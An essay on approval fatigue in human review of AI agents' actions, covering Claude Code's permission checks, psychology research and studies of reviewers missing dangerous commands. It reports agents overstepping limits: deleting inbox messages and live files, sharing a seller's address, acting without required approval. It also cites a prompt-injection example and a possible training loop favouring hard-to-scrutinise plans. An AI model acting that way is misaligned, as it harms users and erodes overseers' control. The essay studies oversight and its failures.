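# Approval Fatigue and Rubber-Stamping in the Oversight of AI Agents, and Whether a Record of Approvals Can Justify Autonomy

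## How AI agents ask for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. In most agents, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, proposes each action based on the task and the results so far. Ordinary software then performs the action and returns the result to the model. A wrong action can delete files, spend money or publish something private, so the software often pauses before acting and shows a person an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or deny one proposed action. The person who answers, often the agent's user, is the *reviewer*.

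### One task, from request to prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its permission system in detail. In Manual mode, a person reviews most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose a developer using this mode types, "The login test fails. Find out why, fix it and push the fix." (Pushing uploads the changed code to the copy that colleagues share.)

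Every action the model proposes goes through the same checks in the same order, which Anthropic sets out for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code:

1. *Hooks*, small programs that the user or the user's company can write, inspect the action and may deny it.
2. A matching *deny rule* blocks the action.
3. A matching *ask rule* sends the action to a person.
4. The *permission mode*, the overall setting for the session, may settle the matter. In Manual mode it does not.
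5. A matching *allow rule* lets the action run. Some actions need no rule at this step, such as reading a file in the project folder.
6. Whatever remains becomes an approval prompt.

In the login task, the model first proposes searching the project for the word "login". A search changes nothing, so it runs at step 5 without a prompt. The model then proposes editing one file and running the project's tests with `npm test`. No rule covers either action, so the software prompts the developer for each. Last, the model proposes `git push`. The developer's company has a deny rule for commands that begin with those words, so the software blocks the push at step 2 without asking the developer. An allow rule for this particular push would not help, since deny rules come first however specific the allow rule is.

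All of this happens outside the model, where rules determine which of the model's proposed actions the software runs. An instruction in plain language only influences what the model proposes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

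### What the reviewer sees and can choose

In Anthropic's example, the prompt for `npm test` has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and a note that the command requires approval. The user can answer the question "Do you want to proceed?" in four ways: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no.

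These answers appear one line apart but differ greatly in how much they permit. A plain "yes" lets one command run once. "Don't ask again" saves an *allow rule*, a standing permission that lets every action in a class run without a prompt. Here the class is every command that begins with `npm test`, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same project. If the reviewer gives this answer to a line that chains several commands, the software can save up to five rules at once. Permission to edit files, however, lapses when the session ends. Switching to auto mode hands later decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. After a "no", the agent stops unless the reviewer types a reason, which the agent receives before continuing.

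Users can also write allow rules by hand, and small differences in wording can greatly change what the agent may do. The rule `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that discard or publish work. Some rules permit more than they appear to. Anthropic warns that `devbox run *` also allows a command that deletes the current folder, because `devbox run` runs whatever command follows it.

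A user can turn off nearly all prompts by starting Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Anthropic advises this only on an isolated machine where the agent cannot do damage, and the user must first accept responsibility in a warning dialog. The option is attractive because a developer who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* noted in March 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that software practitioners' responses to approval requests ranged from careful reading through skimming and approval by default to blanket permission.

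Most new users of Claude Code now start in auto mode rather than Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and Anthropic now lists it as the starting setting for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users still answer approval prompts when they choose Manual mode, when one of their own ask rules applies, and when the automated reviewer has blocked the agent several times. People also answer approval prompts in many other products.

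### Agents for email, purchases and files

Outside programming, users have much the same choices: allow, ask or block. Yan built a version for people without a software background, in which the user picks "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in September 2026 that Meta's consumer agent Muse needs approval before it sends mail or completes a purchase. A separate program, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet and decides whether to ask the user.

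In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and accessed Gmail freely. Products that offered an alternative to constant prompts often used an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control.

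An agent may act without asking even when its settings require approval. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Permissions were also sometimes hard to revoke. When a user reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the session still had the folder access granted earlier. Michael and Roesner observed these closed products from the outside, and the products change quickly, so the findings may not describe the current versions.

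Most of the research systems are designed to ask users for approval less often. Twelve of the 21 reduce the work of writing rules, some by accepting plain language and others by predicting the right permissions from the user's request or past choices. Only three have the user decide, while the agent is working, whether an action is acceptable. Two of those three, IsolateGPT and GAAP, also apply each answer to later requests. Another two proposals update their rules from the user's answers and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that this assumes "a one-time decision extrapolates to all future circumstances". The "don't ask again" answer in Claude Code also extends one decision to later requests, but the user can see the saved rule and remove it.

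### Why a proposed action can be dangerous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An agent may pursue the right goal but go beyond what the user asked for or authorised, which is *overreach* (Anthropic's word is "overeager"). *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The seller, a YouTuber named Matt Robb, had let Muse manage his listings for a day. According to TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again*, Muse also accepted a low offer and told the buyer "Yep I'm here!" while Robb was out. Robb could easily have decided whether to send this buyer his address if Muse had asked. In coding examples from Anthropic's own incident log, one agent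 deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter a live database.

An *honest mistake* is a different failure, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. One job involved clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. A reviewer would probably have found this mistake much harder to catch, because clearing the old copy was part of the job and the text of a command need not show where the folders pointed.

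In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or other content that the agent reads. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send a project's secret keys to a web address "for validation".

Finally, the model may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice. But by August, Osmonbekov (2026) had reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that three companies had admitted that their agents had "gone rogue". This may not mean the agents were misaligned, since people use the phrase just as readily for overreach.

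A reviewer does not need to know which of these four causes led to an action. Anthropic's answer to all of them is to block the action, and a reviewer can do the same by rejecting the prompt, but it is difficult to recognise such an action in time.

### Measuring a reviewer

Four rates describe what happens at the prompt. The *harm rate* (p) is the share of proposed actions in a class that would do harm if they ran. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects when shown them, and the *false rejection rate* (f) is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejects. The *approval rate* is the share of all prompts that the reviewer approves. It follows from the other three:

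approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

Take 1,000 invented prompts, of which 20 are harmful, so that p is 2%. Two reviewers answer the same 1,000.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected, of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Harmless actions rejected, of 980 | 12 | 29 |
| Prompts approved, of 1,000 | 970 | 970 |
| **Approval rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 5% |
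| False rejection rate (f) | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Harmful actions that run | 2 | 19 |

Both reviewers approve 970 prompts and reject 30, but the careless one lets through 19 harmful actions and the careful one only 2. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, would do about as well as the careless reviewer.

A log of answers gives the approval rate, but the other figures in the table can't be calculated without finding out which actions were harmful. Other harm rates would also fit the same log. If none of the 1,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer who rejected 30 of them would still have a 97% approval rate, and the log would contain no evidence about detection. If 100 were harmful, at least 70 of them ran, even if all 30 rejections were correct. A high approval rate therefore limits how many harmful actions the reviewer can have stopped (here, at most 30 in 1,000),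 but it doesn't show whether the agent was safe or the reviewer was inattentive.

The 97% figure is realistic, since Anthropic reported that share for Claude Code's permission prompts in August 2026. It is unclear from this figure whether reviewers keep checking as the prompts accumulate or their detection rate falls. It is also unclear what hundreds of approvals of the same kind of action show about whether that action is safe to run without asking.

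## Why attention to repeated requests declines

*Approval fatigue* is the fall in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate. Tiredness is one cause, but a well-rested person can also approve a harmful action without really checking it. Psychologists have studied at least five mechanisms that could explain this: habituation, vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect, automation complacency and automation bias. Most of their experiments used visual searches, flight simulators or security warnings, so applying the results to AI agents takes some guesswork. It is still useful to distinguish the causes, because a remedy for one may not affect another.

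### Habituation

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines habituation as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". When a person first sees a warning, they form a mental model of it. The brain compares later warnings with this model, and when they look alike, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. People do not choose to do this and may not notice it. Habituation affects whether a reviewer takes in a prompt. It differs from *habit*, a learned response to a cue, which affects how the reviewer answers, for example by pressing Enter whenever a prompt appears.

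The decline begins almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones.

Vance and colleagues followed people for longer, recording their brain activity and eye movements in a laboratory as they viewed security warnings and ordinary software images over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and across the week, and a day's rest restored only part of it. To check that participants were engaged, the researchers asked them to rate the severity of every image, and report that they did so 99.8% of the time. Participants therefore kept answering as their attention fell, a decline that a log of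 approvals would not show because it contains only the answers.

The second experiment ran for three weeks outside the laboratory. People saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices, and they heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks passed. The decline was considerably slower among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

An older experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise is perhaps closer to approving an agent's actions. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. Approval prompts are similar in that the title, layout and buttons stay the same while the line describing the action changes.

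If people habituate to approval prompts, they should therefore be more likely to miss a dangerous command in a familiar-looking prompt than in an unfamiliar one, and the problem should start within a few prompts rather than after hours of work. Vance and colleagues criticise earlier laboratory studies for showing people far more warnings than they would normally see. That criticism probably applies less to coding agents, since a developer who reviews every edit and command can easily see dozens of prompts in one sitting.

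### Long watches, tiredness and time pressure

*Vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection during a long watch for signals that are infrequent or hard to notice. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying it during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could work efficiently. Participants watched a pointer jump around a blank clock face about once a second and had to press a button when it made a double jump, which happened at long and irregular intervals. Sessions typically lasted two hours, but detection had dropped noticeably after half an hour. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency in the same time, and the air force responded by shortening their shifts.

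Vigilance decrement is usually explained by the effort of attending to something on which almost nothing happens, and by thoughts drifting elsewhere. This explanation fits monitoring an agent's log better than answering approval prompts. Mackworth's participants had to notice for themselves that something had happened, as does a person who watches a running log and can interrupt the agent. An approval prompt stops the agent until the reviewer answers, so the reviewer can't overlook that a decision is due. The reviewer can still decide badly, but if vigilance decrement is the reason, errors should depend more on the time spent reviewing than on the number of prompts. Fifty prompts in ten minutes should then lead to fewer errors than fifty prompts over two hours. If habituation is the reason, the shorter session should have no such advantage.

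Ordinary *tiredness* is broader. It can come from poor sleep or a full day of unrelated work, and then it affects the first prompt as much as the fiftieth.

Under *time pressure*, an alert reviewer who could spot a problem may miss it because they spend too little time on the prompt. Agents create this pressure because their work stops while the person reads. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent has two jobs: getting their own task done and overseeing the system that does it. Every careful check delays the user's own task. Taking a break does not relieve this pressure and may increase it.

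### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

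In terms of the rates used for reviewers, the detection rate fell from 93% to 70% because the harm rate fell from 50% to 1%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same figures held for approval prompts:

| | Harm rate of 50% | Harm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in 1,000 prompts | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
| Harmful actions that run | 35 | 3 |

The reviewer misses a larger share of the safer agent's harmful requests, but that agent still does much less harm overall. The low-prevalence effect is a reason to distrust any test of reviewers in which half of the requests are harmful. Someone who extrapolated from the 7% miss rate would expect fewer than one of the 10 harmful actions to get through in real use, when the true number would be three.

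Detection may be far lower for harms that are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seem to have adjusted to how often each item appeared, so a reviewer who is good at catching one common kind of agent mistake could still often miss an unusual one.

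Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three ways in which the rarity of targets could cause searchers to miss them. Searchers may give up sooner, inspecting less of the display before they answer "absent". They may require stronger evidence before they call something a target. They may also be less drawn to the features a target would have. All three could plausibly happen at an approval prompt. A reviewer might read only the first few words of a long command, notice something odd but explain it away, or pass over the dangerous part because nothing like it comes to mind.

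Becker and colleagues note that the effect persisted when experimenters forced people to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a target and told participants afterwards where it was, detection in the ordinary trials improved without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In earlier work, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets had raised both detection and false alarms.

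Rarity may also not be a separate cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches, with targets present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of their analyses, the frequency of targets explained little about the misses beyond what mind wandering already explained. If this is right, people miss rare targets partly because they are bored, and the low-prevalence effect overlaps with vigilance decrement. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains everything, because the rival statistical models often fit the data about equally well and two decades of earlier work also point to a direct effect of rarity.

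All of these experiments involve finding an object in an image. Judging a command requires knowledge as well as search. A reviewer can read `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder `build`, and still not know whether anyone needs that folder. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to command approval more reliably than its size.

### Automation complacency

*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the classic demonstration, a flight simulation in which twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine missed some, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

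For half of the participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it alternated between the two. Both groups began with similar detection rates. After the fourth block, the group with variable automation caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the detection rate of the group with constant automation stayed low. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never caught up.

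Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people form an opinion of a device early and then stop revising it, particularly when their experience of it is repetitive. In support of this idea, it made no significant difference within the constant group whether the routine caught 14 malfunctions or only 9, so people became complacent even about a mediocre system when its performance was consistent. The experimenters had also told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable and needed supervision, which casts doubt on how much a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" can achieve.

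In two experiments with 40 participants in total, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that complacency depended on having other tasks to do. When participants had other tasks, a gap in failure detection between constant and variable automation appeared after about 20 minutes, but when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently under both. Someone who answers an agent's prompts while writing emails is in the riskier position, and being free to do other work is much of the reason for using an agent.

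### Automation bias

A complacent reviewer doesn't look at the evidence, while one with *automation bias* may look at it and still accept the system's suggestion over it. Automation bias can also lead reviewers to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, an error that is hard to tell from complacency from the outside.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that, on events where the aid failed, volunteers who had it responded at much lower rates than those who relied on their instruments alone. In a related report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka compared the same events with and without an aid and found that people with one did modestly better when it worked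 properly. The aid caused the overlooked problems, since people without it did not make the same errors on the same events.

An approval prompt encourages this bias because it recommends an action the agent has already chosen, often in a reassuring phrase such as "Run the test suite". Mitchell and colleagues say that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Unlike the other mechanisms, automation bias needs no build-up, so it can affect the first prompt of the day. It can also affect a reviewer who reads every word.

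### One missed prompt, six explanations

Suppose a developer has approved 50 harmless prompts over two hours. The 51st has the description "Remove old test output", but the command deletes a folder named `uploads`. The developer approves it, even though the project's notes, open in another window, state that this folder holds the only copy of some customers' files.

| Cause | What happened | What would probably have helped |
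|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The box looked like the previous 50, and the developer barely took in the command | A prompt that looked different |
| Vigilance decrement or tiredness | The developer's attention had faded after two hours | A break |
| Time pressure | The developer had a deadline and spent one second on the prompt | More time or fewer prompts |
| Low prevalence | The developer expected nothing harmful and stopped reading before the folder's name | Recent experience of harmful requests |
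| Automation complacency | The developer trusted the agent and was busy with an email | Reviewing as the only task |
| Automation bias | The developer read the command and the notes, but believed the description | Judging the command before seeing the description |

The log would contain the same entry whatever the cause. To find the cause, an experimenter would have to change one condition at a time, for example by showing the same command to a rested reviewer, in a new layout, or without the agent's description. Several causes could also act together, so removing one might not be enough to restore attention.

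A break should help the tired developer. It does much less to offset the effect of low prevalence, because harmful requests are just as rare afterward, though it may help somewhat if Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering. The incomplete overnight recovery in the fMRI experiment suggests that a break only partly reverses habituation.

Changing a prompt's layout can make a habituated developer look again, but it gives a complacent one no new reason to doubt the agent, and it won't change the mind of a developer who believes the description. Mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests with the real prompts makes requests that look dangerous less rare. But Becker and colleagues found that extra targets mainly helped people find targets of the same kind, so practice at spotting dangerous deletions might do little to help a reviewer spot a leaked password.

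### Skills that fade

Everything in the table applies only if the developer could have recognised the danger. But people can lose that ability over months or years, and neither rest nor a better prompt will restore it.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues take as their starting point. The more a system can do, the less its operator practises the work or keeps track of what is going on. The operator must still step in when something unusual happens, but by then is badly prepared to do so.

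Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with AI agents, which they sum up as "Oversight degrades the overseer." A person who delegates work has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build knowledge of the subject. The person also loses *situation awareness*, an understanding of what the system is doing and what it means. Judging an agent's plan requires both subject knowledge and situation awareness, so the reviewer relies more on shortcuts and approves more on trust. The agent then does more of the work. Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never acquire the skills.

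Only some of their evidence concerns agents. The most detailed is a 2026 study of experienced developers by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (Passi co-wrote both papers). Developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. *"I'm not reading all of that"*, a workshop paper by Catalan and colleagues, provides early evidence that engineers mostly think quickly and automatically when they work with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues also quote developers, one of whom calls the approval process "stultifying". This is decent evidence that people review agents' work superficially, but much weaker evidence that their skills have declined, since a highly skilled developer can take the same shortcuts.

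The evidence for lost skill comes from other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, a 1995 paper on operators who performed poorly when they had to take over from automation, and research on boredom among people supervising several drones. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those participants were not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is at most an indirect measure of the ability to spot a dangerous command.

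Most of this evidence is about people who stop doing the work themselves, so it supports a narrower claim than the slogan, that delegating work erodes the skills needed to oversee it. A developer who still writes a good deal of code by hand might review an agent's work for years without losing much skill, and might even learn from it, but someone who only approves prompts doesn't get the practice that protects those skills.

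Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that adaptation will fail. Long-term studies of the same reviewers would be more informative.

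Weaker review could also affect the agents. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether users approve or reject a system's actions. A tired or deskilled reviewer tends to approve plans that are fluent, confident and easy to skim. If a developer counts those approvals as successes, training can favour such plans, which are harder to scrutinise, and reviewers then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. It could arise without any intention to mislead reviewers if training rewards approvals that no longer depend on whether the action was right.

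## How far people stop checking what agents ask to do

In a coding study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and put one clearly dangerous command among each person's approval prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. This is the most direct evidence available on how well reviewers check what agents ask to do. Surveys and usage data from real projects are mostly consistent with this result, but they can't show how many harmful actions the reviewers missed.

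### One dangerous command per session

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the research vendor running the study recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. A *seeded test* is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, placed among real prompts to see whether the reviewer rejects it.

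Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). In 800 cases the automated reviewer blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester rejected a command that the automated reviewer allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
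| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person checking every command alongside the automated reviewer would have raised the number caught by just six, from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). That gain applies only to people who review like these testers. Someone who caught 90% of what the automated reviewer missed would have brought the total to about 99%.

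The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They rejected 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline, but it explains few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had rejected dangerous commands at the early rate, they would have caught about 179, which is 36 more than they did, and still missed about 874.

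So most of the failure was already there early in the session. The calculation rules out build-up within one session as the main cause, but repetition may still have contributed. Habituation begins almost at once, and testers who had used coding agents before may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes".

The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate how much any one person's checking declined. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Randomizing when the swap happened would largely remove this problem, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the timing was random or how many testers fell into each group.

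### Would developers do better on their own code?

The test setting probably inflated the number of misses at least somewhat, because the testers had no project of their own to protect and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Some may have read the command, decided it could do little harm in a throwaway test environment, and approved it knowingly. The vendor recorded each tester's answer but apparently not the reason for it, so these people count as misses too. Asking testers immediately afterwards what they had approved would have distinguished them from testers who never took in the command.

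Other parts of the design probably made the task easier than real review. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like a reasonable next step. A command swapped into a prompt also probably fits the surrounding work less well than one the agent proposed itself.

The net effect of these influences is hard to estimate. But even if developers working on their own projects caught twice the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still approve nearly three quarters of them. Sampling error matters much less because, with this many testers, it is only about two percentage points either way.

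Anthropic also did not report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, which is a more serious gap. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones after 50 prompts. Early in the session they clearly could tell the two apart, though not well.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes an independent blog on AI tools, found the result for human reviewers easy to believe and agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims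 about prompt injection.

The 89% figure calls for more caution than the 13.6% figure because it depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. In March, Anthropic reported that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

### Poor detection without a long session

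No other team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The closest independent test is much smaller. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of their 120 unsafe requests (55%).

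Fatigue is an unlikely explanation here, because a session lasted about 20 minutes, the volunteers had nothing else to do, and they took a median of 16 seconds over each decision. Many lacked the information they needed. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, including this one, a reviewer had to know about earlier steps to see the problem.

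Other volunteers saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, though their median decision time was longer, at 39 seconds. They also rejected slightly more of the harmless requests, 12.5% against 8.3%. With only 20 people in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but better information does seem to have helped.

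Real prompts are often closer to the poor version. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common formats. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file.

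This could explain less of Anthropic's result than of Hossain and colleagues' result, because Anthropic chose commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Even so, a command that is obviously destructive to a security engineer may not be to everyone who answers prompts. Anthropic calls the participants "paid professional testers" in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, so it is unclear how much each of them knew about shell commands.

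The volunteers with the conventional prompt still rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did even early in a session. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. But the volunteers had only one job, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe. In the experiments on complacency and rare targets, both conditions improved detection. A developer who is busy with other work and whose agent rarely proposes anything unsafe has neither advantage.

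### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, so the share they rejected fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. This could mean that approval fatigue is spreading, and Anthropic suggests that an approval rate of 97% means many people click through by reflex.

The approval rate may also have risen because the agent's proposals improved between March and August, leaving less to reject. The group of people answering prompts changed too, because some users switched to auto mode after Anthropic introduced it in March. Allow rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove the prompts that users are most willing to approve. The share of users with such rules was growing, so the rise is somewhat surprising, but it can't show whether users were checking less without data on which actions were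 harmful.

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. They might scrutinise commands more if commands were as rare and readable as plans.

The 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for single actions measure different things. People reject plans because they prefer another approach, want a smaller change or remember something they forgot to mention. Few of those plans would have done any harm. Once a user has corrected a plan, the actions that follow are more likely to be what the user wanted, so a low rejection rate for those actions is partly a sign that the earlier check worked.

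Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, often one broad enough to cover almost anything. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 62% includes both people who stopped the prompts for `npm test` once and may still read all the others carefully, and people who used bypass mode, which shows almost no prompts.

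The approval rate leaves out a large part of what agents do, because actions that run without a prompt are counted in neither the 97% nor the 3%. If the users most tired of prompts switched to bypass mode, the remaining reviewers may be more patient than the average user.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and linked 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files (a few reports belong to both groups). These counts don't measure how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

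Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

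This comparison involves real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have switched to manual approval because the work was risky. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't mean that 6.3% of all manually approved sessions go badly wrong. The safest conclusion is that manual approval let some serious, unrequested harm through.

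### What developers say about their own checking

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring".

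In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. They could choose more than one answer. Some people gave reasons other than repetition for not checking. An interviewee with three hours left before a deadline described reading none of the requests, then testing the result and shipping it if it worked.

All of this is self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share who have become less careful is probably higher. They recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

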